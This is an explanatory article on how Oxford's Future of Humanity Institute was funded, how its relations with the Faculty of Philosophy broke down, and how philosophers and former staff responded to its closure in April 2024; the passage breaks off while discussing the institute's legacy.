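# How academic philosophers responded to the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2024

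## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and how did it come to close?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, particularly the dangers that might cut them short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it throughout its existence. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, although most of its later staff were not philosophers. Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024.

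Academic philosophers wrote little about the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and most of the public evidence comes from people who had worked there. On the day FHI closed, a four-paragraph statement replaced its website. Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), usually called the Final Report, gives a much longer history. Sandberg was one of the first researchers Bostrom hired and stayed to the end, and he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. In November 2024, the journalist Tom Ough added interviews with former staff in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an article he expanded into a book chapter, *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025).

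### A three-year project

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty when he learned that James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future, planned to fund research at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, which Ough describes as the university's largest benefaction up to then. A small part of it funded FHI, enough to support a few people for three years.

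The money reached FHI through the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which supports interdisciplinary research across the university. So from the start, one part of Oxford funded FHI and another administered it.

In its early years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books from the group between November 2005 and July 2007, but concedes that some of this work was done more to meet the terms of a grant than to pursue FHI's own interests. The European Union funded the first large project, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of technology to improve human abilities.

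The institute lasted nineteen years instead of three because funders kept renewing their support. The Martin School extended its first grant and then made a second. Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid for a study of the risks that arise when a whole industry relies on the same imperfect models of catastrophe. Larger donors arrived after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines more capable than people, became a bestseller.

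### What FHI studied

Existential risk was central to FHI's work for most of its history. Sandberg defines existential risks as ways humanity can fail, either by going extinct prematurely or by losing its long-term potential. A collapse that people survived but civilisation could never recover from would therefore count as an existential catastrophe.

Longtermism, a term that comes up constantly in discussions of FHI, is the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. One source of it is Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which starts from the idea that the future could contain an enormous amount of happiness. If that is right, even slightly reducing the chance of losing that future has a very large expected value, so longtermists see existential risk as a moral priority as well as a research topic.

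Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher and another of Bostrom's early recruits, helped found it. It first focused on poverty in developing countries. As many of its members took up longtermism, FHI's subject became one of the movement's main causes, and a foundation with roots in the movement became FHI's largest funder.

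Sandberg presents FHI's changes of topic as deliberate. Researchers would look for a neglected question, try to show that progress on it was possible, draw other people in and then move on. By 2010 they were winding down the work on human enhancement because they had decided it was likely to matter less than global catastrophes or artificial intelligence (AI). Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. FHI hired technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up a programme on AI governance, the study of how societies should manage the development and use of AI, and this became FHI's largest team. FHI also had a group working on biological threats and, in its later years, a small programme on whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally.

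The work closest to academic philosophy was often about how to reason without precedents. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand examined the claim that particle accelerators carry a minuscule risk of destroying the planet. If physicists calculate the risk at one in a billion, the chance of a mistake in their theory, model or arithmetic is probably far greater, so the calculated figure cannot simply be taken as the probability of disaster. Other work dealt with what FHI researchers called the anthropic shadow. People can only look back on a history that someone survived, so the record of past disasters may understate how common the worst ones are. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall accounted for that sort of bias when they estimated an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction. Sandberg regards their result as a strong case that human-made risks are larger than natural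 ones.

### Money and numbers

Nearly all the money came from outside the Faculty. Sandberg gives these figures for the main grants and donations:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin 21st Century School | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2m, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Other private donors | before 2016 | £760,000 |
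| Future of Life Institute, a US charity | 2015 | $1.8m |
| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m |

The first four rows total about £4.4 million for more than a decade of work, and the 2018 award was worth up to three times as much. Oxford University announced in *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* that the donation behind the award was the largest in the Faculty's history to that point. The donor, Open Philanthropy, is the grant-making organisation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and takes much of its approach from effective altruism.

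The headline figure was a maximum, however. Oxford had a firm commitment of £6 million at the outset, and the rest depended on FHI hiring people. *Future of Humanity Institute*, the grant record of the funder, Open Philanthropy, gives a slightly higher maximum of £13,428,434 over three years. It lists $12,250,810 as committed after the last update in January 2021, roughly £9 million at the time. According to Sandberg, a large part of the grant was never spent. He blames the Faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and later hiring freezes, but gives no figure for the unspent sum. The terms of the award explain this at least in outline, since the money was mostly for staff and FHI could not use it for that purpose without hiring.

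FHI expanded for about two years. In 2018 it opened a Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers two years at the institute, and began funding Oxford doctoral students in fields including law, zoology and clinical medicine. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, as well as interns, summer fellows and visitors.

### Inside the Faculty

FHI was formally part of the Faculty. The Faculty listed it as one of its major research centres in its submission to REF 2021, the national exercise that assesses research at British universities. The submission also listed the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a younger centre that combines philosophy and economics to study how to do the most good. Professors of the Faculty, including Bostrom, directed all of these centres.

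In practice FHI could raise money and choose its questions, but it could not appoint anyone or spend a grant by itself. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels. At his interview in July 2005, Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the philosophers assessing him. He writes that the panels constrained some early research appointments, because candidates needed work that outside philosophers could follow. University pay scales applied to everyone. Grants went into a Faculty account, and FHI had to wait for the Faculty to release the money even after the funder and the university had approved it.

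FHI hired people for two or three years at a time and, by Sandberg's rough estimate, offered an extension to about 30 per cent of them. He defends the practice, arguing that short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual candidates, since dismissing anyone at Oxford is close to impossible. But they also meant that whoever controlled renewals could end the institute without dismissing anyone.

As FHI grew, its staff became less like the rest of the Faculty. Sandberg had trained in computational neuroscience, and Eric Drexler, another senior researcher, was an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. The teams that grew fastest worked on AI and biosecurity. Ough reports that FHI came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers, which fits everything else on record about the staff. Ough also reports that FHI became larger than the Faculty itself, but this is harder to assess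 without a headcount for the Faculty, which Ough doesn't give.

### From the freeze to the closure

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the trouble began in 2020, when "the Faculty imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring". Sandberg uses almost the same words in the Final Report. Ough writes that the university froze hiring in late 2020, and he lists the fundraising freeze as one of several further measures.

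These may be two descriptions of the same act. The Faculty is part of the university, and Ough also writes of Oxford's "administrative headwinds", a phrase that FHI had applied specifically to the Faculty. But a decision by the Faculty's own officers would differ from an instruction from the central university, and neither account cites a letter or minute showing which it was.

Ough reports that the freeze eased briefly from time to time, when the two sides negotiated an exception. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $3,121,861 to FHI's programmes for early-career researchers, labelled 2021 and routed through the university. If Oxford took that money, the bar on fundraising had exceptions too.

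FHI nevertheless shrank quickly. The AI governance team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Other lead researchers and many junior ones also left. In the same year, FHI moved to Trajan House, an office building it shared with GPI and several effective altruist charities. By June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Sandberg mentions that from 2022 FHI could no longer update its own website.

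In January 2023 Bostrom published an email about race and intelligence that he had written in 1996, along with an apology. The university suspended him during an investigation, and he returned to his duties that August. Late in 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. One of them, the AI researcher Lewis Hammond, told Ough that he heard about the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk, said that FHI was closing and asked for the computer back.

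Oxford's research repository gives 12 April 2024 as the deposit date of Sandberg's Final Report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). FHI closed four days later, on 16 April. According to Ough, Ord put the closing statement online after a gathering of staff and friends in an Oxford pub. Most of the statement is about FHI's research and the organisations that grew out of it. One paragraph covers the conflict with the Faculty but gives no reason for the freeze.

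Oxford University told the philosophy news blog Daily Nous that it had decided to close the institute, which it described as "a research centre in the Faculty of Philosophy". The LessWrong forum thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* reproduces the comment.

Bostrom left Oxford at the same time. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (Daily Nous, 2024) reported his departure on 18 April. Later that year he told Ough that the end had come as a relief and that he had had enough of academia. His curriculum vitae lists his Oxford professorship from 2008 to 2024 and his current post as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded.

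## What did Daily Nous and other philosophers say?

The Daily Nous post reporting Bostrom's departure was probably the most prominent notice of the closure in the philosophy press. Many academics read the blog, which is edited by the philosopher Justin Weinberg, for news of appointments, disputes and deaths in the profession. The post appeared two days after FHI closed and consisted largely of quotations.

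### Reasons not public

Daily Nous wrote that the closure "appears to be the result of decisions by Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy". Its two sources, FHI's closing statement and Sandberg's Final Report, both came from FHI, and it quoted the complaints about the Faculty from each. They are good evidence that there was a freeze, since the people who wrote them had experienced it, but much weaker evidence of why the Faculty imposed it, because nobody from the Faculty had explained.

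Daily Nous said that the Faculty's reasons were not public. It listed some possibilities, including personnel or administrative issues, shifts in funding priorities, dissatisfaction with FHI's research, or something else, and asked commenters not to speculate about them.

How a reader judges the Faculty depends heavily on which of these explanations is right. If the trouble was administrative, the dispute was about how to run an institute. If the Faculty acted because it disliked the research, then philosophers used their power over contracts to end work they thought poor, which raises questions of academic freedom. Funding priorities fit the facts least well, since outside donors paid for nearly everything at FHI, though even a well-funded institute takes up its host's staff time.

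There was a reasonable case for asking people not to guess. A philosophy faculty is small, so a theory about "personnel" would soon have pointed to particular individuals, and Oxford had ended its investigation of Bostrom only eight months earlier. But the request ruled out discussion of the most important question where philosophers were most likely to discuss it. Daily Nous readers include people who have chaired departments and sat on appointment panels, and some of them could have said how often a university stops its own institutes from raising money.

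People who mostly knew less also speculated online about the closure. In the LessWrong thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, one user passed on gossip that the trouble was largely due to attempts to expand the AI governance team and the Research Scholars Programme, which meant hiring many junior people. Another user replied that this was misleading, or at best a small part of the story. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user wondered whether Oxford had feared for its reputation, whether other philosophers were jealous of FHI's money and attention, or whether the cause was ordinary incompetence. None of these users provided documents to support their claims, and their guesses don't show what academic philosophers thought.

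### Oxford's two statements

Oxford gave the same comment to Daily Nous and the student newspaper Cherwell, which printed all but the last sentence in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. That spring, the Oxford Times printed a different statement from the university in *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. Ough received this second statement when he sent the university detailed questions for his November 2024 article.

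| | Text given to Daily Nous and Cherwell | Text given to the Oxford Times and Ough |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | "Oxford University" | Nobody named ("the decision was made") |
| Why | No reason, though the decision was "difficult" | Regular consideration of "the best structures" for research |
| The Faculty | Named as FHI's home | Not mentioned |
| The freeze | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FHI's work | An "important contribution", with thanks to the research team | An "important contribution", without the thanks |
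| Future work | Researchers elsewhere in Oxford are likely to continue | The same |

The university seems to have used two texts at about the same time. The second lacks the admission of a "difficult decision", but the dates don't support reading it as a later revision. Ough describes the text he received as the statement Oxford released when FHI closed, and the Oxford Times article supports his account.

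Only the text given to Daily Nous identifies who decided to close FHI, and it names the university. FHI's people blamed the Faculty. Both could be right, since the Faculty could have frozen hiring and let the contracts run out, leaving a university body to wind up what remained. FHI's closing statement fits this reading. It attributes the freeze and the decision on contracts to the Faculty, but says only that the institute "was closed down", without naming who closed it.

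The second text comes closer to giving a reason, but it only describes a procedure. A university that regularly considers its research structures might close any centre, and Oxford did not say what it had found wrong with this one. It also did not name a committee or say when the review took place. The date matters because the Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. If the review came after that, Oxford was reviewing an institute that was about to have no staff.

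Bostrom is the only public source for a more specific reason. He told Ough that the university said it was closing FHI because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage it. Bostrom had also asked whether his 1996 email played any part, and the university told him it had not. Ough adds that Oxford has not contradicted this account, though that does not confirm it. The explanation is plausible, since FHI's staff had complained for years that the Faculty could not keep up with their paperwork, and it would put the closure under "administrative issues" on the Daily Nous list. It leaves open whether the donors' money could have paid for more administrators.

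Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, was the philosopher best placed to say more, but he chose not to comment when Ough asked him for an interview. Ough repeats in his later book chapter that the university answered his questions only with the prepared statement, which he calls "vague". The LessWrong user who posted the other text called it a "non-statement". That is a little unfair, since Oxford at least took responsibility for the decision there, but neither text would help a philosopher judge whether the decision was a good one.

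### Chappell and the frozen money

Richard Yetter Chappell, a moral philosopher at the University of Miami who has defended effective altruism in his academic work, had commented on the Effective Altruism Forum a day before the Daily Nous post. Writing beneath an excerpt from Sandberg's Final Report, he called the closure really sad news and hoped the staff had other jobs to go to, which he noted was far from certain in academia. The freeze on fundraising shocked him. He said it sounded "extremely unusual" and hoped to eventually learn more about the reasons for "this extraordinary institutional hostility". He wondered whether the university had damaged its own finances for the sake of academic politics.

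Chappell had reason to be surprised. Universities often stop hiring when they are short of money, but a ban on raising money can only make a shortage worse. The ban does not by itself show hostility, though. A faculty might refuse new grants because it disliked the people who would spend them, or because it could not administer the grants it already had, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. Chappell knew of the freeze from FHI's account and did not claim to know more.

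An anonymous user replied to him about four hours later that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020, and that the fundraising freeze was therefore unusual but not fatal. The user asked instead what administrative and organisational problems at FHI could have led the Faculty to take such an unusual step, and why the two sides could not resolve them over the next two or three years.

The £10 million figure is doubtful. The user supported it by quoting a remark about unspent grant money from Sandberg, who gave no amount. By January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed less than £10 million under its 2018 grant, and FHI had already been paying staff from that grant for some time. The figure could be right only if FHI also held a lot of money from other donors. The user may instead have counted money that FHI would receive only if it hired more people.

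Chappell and the anonymous user both focused on fundraising, but the hiring freeze probably did more damage. Even with a smaller balance, FHI could have gone without new donations for a while. But because its contracts were short, a hiring freeze would shrink it steadily however much money it had.

The user's question was a useful correction to Chappell's, but it was loaded in the other direction because it presupposed that problems at FHI had prompted the freeze. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the one person in the thread with direct experience, had worked at FHI and dealt with the Faculty for four years. He wrote that both sides had contributed to the breakdown. He worked there well before the freeze, though, so he could not say what the Faculty was thinking in 2020.

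### Farewells

FHI's own philosophers took its closure more calmly than some of its admirers did. In a statement to the Guardian, which the Oxford Times quoted, Bostrom complained of "a pressure to conform" and a "death by bureaucracy". But he had also written on his website that FHI had "basically served out its purpose", because this kind of research now had much broader support, and he mentioned the stifling bureaucracy there only in parentheses. A reader copied the passage into the forum thread on Sandberg's report. It ends with a bracketed update giving the date of the closure, so Bostrom had apparently written the rest beforehand. He had some reason to decide that the institute's work was done, since he could not save it, but his remark is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Oxford closed FHI in its prime.

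Ord said something similar in his eulogy at the staff's gathering in the pub. According to Ough, he called FHI's death "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. The word is striking coming from Ord, one of the few philosophers who watched the whole decline from inside, because it implies that no single decision by the Faculty explains the outcome. He also pointed out that the institute had far outlasted its first grant and that the organisations it had produced were doing well. He said that perhaps nothing would replace the particular kind of place FHI had been, and that perhaps this was all right.

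The most thoughtful outside tribute came from Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers in Sweden. His university profile shows a career mostly in probability theory, with a more recent turn towards existential risk and AI safety. He was a friend of Sandberg's and had visited FHI in 2012 and 2016. On 19 April, Häggström wrote on his blog that the news had made him very sad. He had put "RIP" in the headline of his first draft but removed it because he did not want the people and ideas that FHI had fostered to rest.

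Häggström thought that Sandberg's short list of FHI's failings was "hardly the full story". He had no inside knowledge, but offered what he called a small speculation, based mostly on introspection. He suggested that to someone who thinks as FHI did, lowering the probability of human catastrophe by even one part in a million is so obviously urgent that justifying the work by ordinary academic standards seems unnecessary, almost perverse. That person may start to ignore some of academia's rituals. If this goes on long enough and nobody steps in, relations with the rest of the university decline and may collapse.

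Häggström's explanation is more interesting than carelessness about paperwork, because it makes FHI's central argument part of the cause. The more value a researcher sees in the long-run future, the less a risk-assessment form will seem to matter. Häggström was also a sympathiser who recognised this fault in himself, which gives his account some weight. But the belief cannot have been enough on its own. GPI worked on many of the same questions under the same Faculty, and in late 2024 Ough cited it as a comparable organisation that had survived. He describes it as less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". Häggström's account also explains little about the conduct of the Faculty, whose officers could have responded to neglected procedures in gentler ways than a freeze.

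Harsher judgements also came from outside academic philosophy. *End of the Future of Humanity*, published in Biopolitical Times by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, described effective altruism, longtermism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism as "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". This criticises FHI's ideas but does not explain what the Faculty objected to.

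Philosophers with no tie to FHI published little about the closure. Leiter Reports, another widely read philosophy blog, had welcomed the institute in October 2005 in a post titled *The Philosophy of the Future*, which said "The future of philosophy may be the philosophy of the future", but it does not seem to have covered the closure. By 2024 most of FHI's researchers worked in other fields, and many philosophers may no longer have thought of it as part of their discipline. They also had very little to argue about, since only one side had published an account of the freeze and a press office had issued two short statements. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they approved of the Faculty's actions.

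## Why did relations with the Faculty of Philosophy break down?

Only Bostrom's former colleagues have given detailed accounts of the quarrel, and they disagree about who was to blame. In the Final Report, the nearest thing to an official version, Sandberg describes FHI's last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He argues that a flexible, fast-moving institute did not fit well inside an organisation with rigid rules and slow decisions. He admits that his history is partial and that others who worked at FHI would tell it differently.

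### Complaints about the Faculty

In Sandberg's best-known example, getting the Faculty to release one small, already approved grant took 308 emails, counting both those read and those written. FHI's administrators jokingly adopted "the Oxford" as a unit for that amount of work. Carrick Flynn, who had volunteered for basic office tasks at FHI and dealt with the emails himself, confirmed the story in the Effective Altruism Forum thread on Sandberg's report. Nobody has published the emails, so an outsider can't tell whether the Faculty was being obstructive or FHI kept sending the wrong paperwork.

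The hiring rules probably mattered more. Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint a senior researcher whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. Candidates also needed a conventional academic background, which he says sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. The Faculty had some reason for caution, since philosophers can't easily judge a biologist, but these rules made it hard to run the interdisciplinary institute it had agreed to house.

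Bostrom told Ough that the Faculty had "a very different cultural mindset". He said it would employ someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired forty years later, look for someone else to teach it. This is a caricature of a real difference, since FHI wanted to hire quickly for topics that it might drop a few years later.

The most serious consequence that Ough reports came during the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led a project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. Accepting the grant would have been too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit meant to spend it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Kulveit's explanation was that academia processes grants too slowly for a crisis, which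 is a criticism of universities in general more than of one philosophy faculty.

All this explains why FHI's staff were unhappy with the Faculty, but not why the Faculty was so unhappy with FHI that it stopped the institute from hiring. An overstretched office might process appointments slowly, but that doesn't account for a ban.

### FHI's own failings

Sandberg gives part of the explanation in the Final Report's section on where FHI failed, conceding that it "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to keep a stable relationship with the Faculty. He adds that FHI several times made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of the university because it misjudged how a message would come across, but he gives no example. He also thinks that FHI "somewhat failed" to replace its informal early structure as it grew. These admissions deserve more weight than his complaints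 because he is criticizing his own side.

The rule breaches Ough heard about were minor. Staff got into trouble for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the Faculty paying the monthly charges. Somebody in the Faculty's office has to find and query a charge like that, and after enough of them that person will be less willing to help FHI, even though no single charge would be a reason to close the institute.

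Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped manage FHI from 2011 to 2015 and became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. After the closure, he recalled that when he arrived at FHI, his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they tried to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh started meeting the man once a month. Nearly everything FHI wanted turned out to be possible, though it sometimes had to tell someone in advance or follow a procedure it had been skipping. Skipping procedures had made a lot of extra work for the administrator. Once FHI stopped doing so, he regularly worked overtime to help it meet deadlines, and on one Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

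Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think the Faculty was blameless, but he put most of the responsibility on Bostrom. When a forum user asked whether Oxford had simply been incompetent, he replied that he would expect "garden variety incompetence on Bostrom's part" in managing the relationship to be a big part of the story, and predicted that it was the single biggest contributor to the outcome. In his view, FHI failed to distinguish its freedom to choose strange questions from its freedom from university procedures. The first was worth defending even if that caused some friction, but most of the procedures FHI resisted had little or no effect on its research, and fighting them used up goodwill that it needed for more important things.

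Flynn drew nearly the opposite conclusion. "FHI died because Oxford killed it," he wrote. He described a struggle that lasted years and harmed the health and family lives of the people who kept the institute running. The Final Report includes a tribute from Bostrom to Tanya Singh, a senior member of the operations staff, who worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Flynn said this sounded like hyperbole, but he had been there and it was true.

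The two men agree that people at FHI were overworked but disagree about why. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that FHI praised people for working absurd hours instead of fixing an arrangement that plainly did not work. He thought FHI could certainly have fixed it in his day, but perhaps not later, when both sides were too frustrated. Flynn replied that he divided the blame differently, but that Ó hÉigeartaigh's view deserved to be taken seriously because he had four years of first-hand experience.

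Ó hÉigeartaigh has the better evidence about the early 2010s, because he tried cooperating with the Faculty and it worked. He was in a weaker position to judge the years just before the freeze. The main criticism of Bostrom's management in those years comes from an anonymous forum user's March 2023 post, *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*. The user claimed that Bostrom's micromanagement had driven out between five and ten administrators in a decade, and that the Faculty had stopped FHI from hiring until it resolved its administrative problems.

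If that is right, the Faculty was trying, at least at first, to make FHI reform rather than close it. No other public account describes the freeze as conditional. However, the user cited no document and was arguing for Bostrom's removal.

A former colleague of Bostrom's, evidently Ó hÉigeartaigh, responded to the post more sympathetically than he would a year later. He wrote that nobody else could have created FHI, and that Bostrom's stubbornness had let it resist academia's constant push towards generic work but had also contributed to the trouble with the university. He suggested appointing a co-director with real authority, and said he had regularly talked Bostrom out of ideas that would have annoyed the university for no good reason.

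### Why the freeze came in 2020

FHI had fit awkwardly within the Faculty for about fifteen years before the Faculty imposed the freeze, so a good explanation has to include something that changed. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened in 2018, when Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty. But FHI also won its largest grant that year and began to expand, which gave the Faculty's office many more contracts and expense claims to handle. Any new chair facing that growth might have tightened the rules, whatever he thought of FHI's philosophy. The staff's testimony is not enough to separate the effect of the new chair from the effect of the expansion.

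In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) describes a 2019 brainstorming session in which FHI staff listed threats to the institute's existence in a shared document and voted on them. Many people suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Ough writes that the freeze still shocked FHI when it came. Perhaps the staff had not believed it would happen, or perhaps few of them returned to the document. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020, when the new rules and limits were accumulating.

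Niel Bowerman, assistant director of FHI from 2015 to 2017, thought the Faculty and FHI valued different things. He told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that other academics cited, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Ough argues that this gap widened as FHI became better known and attracted funding that came with fewer obligations. An academic from another department told him that the philosophers did not seem to think much of the institute, and one former member of FHI wondered whether they were jealous.

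Bowerman's contrast describes the two cultures well, but the Faculty had lived with the difference for more than a decade. It had also listed FHI in its REF 2021 submission, so it was at least willing to take credit for the work. In the March 2023 thread, a forum user who claimed inside information wrote that the dispute had very little to do with FHI's choice of research. The user pointed out that FHI had worked on similar questions for years with the university's support.

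A low opinion of the research could still have made the administrative quarrel worse. If the Faculty's philosophers thought FHI's output was mediocre, they had less reason to tolerate the extra work when the institute doubled its demands on them.

### Appeals and escape plans

Once the freeze was in place, FHI tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to make the case for more autonomy to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. The reaction is understandable, since a donor would have been telling Oxford how to govern one of its own institutes. Sandberg may have had this episode in mind when he wrote about serious missteps.

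Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He sent his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes its tone as gentle. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who did not put enough effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute.

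The letter later reached the Faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. Bostrom told Ough that it was well meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it set FHI back administratively by about a year. The freeze was already months old, so the letter could not have caused it, but it is some of the best evidence of what had gone wrong, because Cotton-Barratt wrote it well before the closure, from a senior position, and told Ough he had hoped to help FHI improve. His criticism also matches that of Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked under Bostrom in a different period.

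Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic of FHI's work, went further, telling Ough that Bostrom's "autocratic" leadership had overridden signs that something was wrong. She considered stubbornness useful in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute that had to survive in a political environment.

To resolve the conflict, senior staff considered keeping Bostrom in charge of research and handing management to a chief executive. In theory this was their best idea, because it directly addressed the fault that Cotton-Barratt had identified, and Ough does not explain why it failed. The staff also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, but they were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. FHI's AI governance team was less reluctant and, according to Sandberg, left to escape the Faculty's restrictions.

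FHI held talks with the Faculty of Physics about moving there. Some staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the plan, but Ough reports no evidence of this. If the philosophers did sabotage it, their motives would be hard to understand, because the move would have relieved them of an institute they found burdensome.

Oxford also seems to have looked for a solution, at least for a while. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in 2022 he was still working with the university on possible solutions. A former employee recalled that the Faculty had formally reviewed FHI early that year, but never heard the outcome. The review may have been the consideration of research "structures" that the university mentioned after the closure. When Singh left in June 2022, the Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours.

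### The scandals of 2022 and 2023

Some outside commentators looked to scandals to explain the closure. The first was the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent backer of effective altruism who was later convicted of fraud. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, suggested that the collapse "may have had something to do with" FHI's closure. FHI did have connections to Bankman-Fried's circle. Ough reports that in the summer before the collapse, people from Trajan House, including FHI staff, were constantly travelling to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to longtermist causes. Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved.

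There is no public evidence that the Faculty held this against FHI. GPI, which was in the same Faculty and outlasted FHI, was arguably more exposed because it employed William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism whom Cherwell described as a friend of Bankman-Fried.

The email about race is a more plausible explanation. Bostrom wrote it in 1996, at 23, to a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. He said he believed Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear that claim. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement, found the email. When Bostrom learned it was about to become public, he released it himself on 9 January 2023, with an apology.

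Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the email. But he also said that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his expertise, and some readers took this to mean he still thought they might. Oxford told the Daily Beast, an American news site, that it condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and was investigating. Jonas Sandbrink, the last full-time researcher in FHI's biosecurity group, resigned and criticised Bostrom's attitude to social justice.

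Torres believes that the email was the last straw for Oxford. The email or the collapse of FTX could have influenced the late 2023 decision on the remaining contracts, which came after both scandals. Neither could have caused the freeze, which began about two years before FTX collapsed and even longer before the email became public.

The investigation cleared Bostrom, and in August 2023 a university representative told him that Oxford did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Oxford said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and denied that the email played any part. These statements count against Torres's view, but not very strongly, because Bostrom is the source for both and a university that had just cleared him could hardly have cited the email as its reason.

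The email could also have done harm even if nobody in the Faculty held it against Bostrom. During the investigation, Oxford barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for FHI. His staff asked the university what would happen to them, but Ough heard that it refused to talk to them, saying this was a matter for the director. So for about seven months, nobody could negotiate on FHI's behalf, though it badly needed someone to. By the time Bostrom returned, the Faculty was only months away from deciding on the contracts.

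Neither the Faculty nor Timpson has said how much weight the Faculty gave to any of this, and the terms of the freeze and the findings of the 2022 review are not public. Ough's closest source to the Faculty's side was an anonymous academic with links to it, who sided with FHI. This academic compared the researchers to a team from the SAS, a British special forces unit, and said they had been "killed by paperwork".

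## What did the closure mean for this research in universities?

Some of the people who most bitterly blamed Oxford for FHI's closure still thought its work would continue. Carrick Flynn wrote that Oxford had killed the institute, but added that dozens of organisations and thousands of people had taken up its mission. "It is safe now," he wrote. Others thought universities had lost something they could not easily rebuild, or that some of the work had never belonged in a philosophy faculty. A few critics thought FHI's ideas had been harmful all along.

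### Had FHI finished its job?

The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement gives the most optimistic view. According to the statement, AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised academic centres now work on topics that once had only a marginal and insecure place in one philosophy department.

There is good evidence that the ideas spread. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar at FHI, listed over a dozen that he thought the institute could claim significant credit for. One was the information hazard, which is true information that could do harm if it got out. Another was the unilateralist's curse, the idea that if any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits will probably go ahead. Ough also notes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at FHI before helping to create reinforcement learning from human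 feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. In his view, the world would have invented AI governance without FHI, but would have had less expertise and noticed the dangers of AI later.

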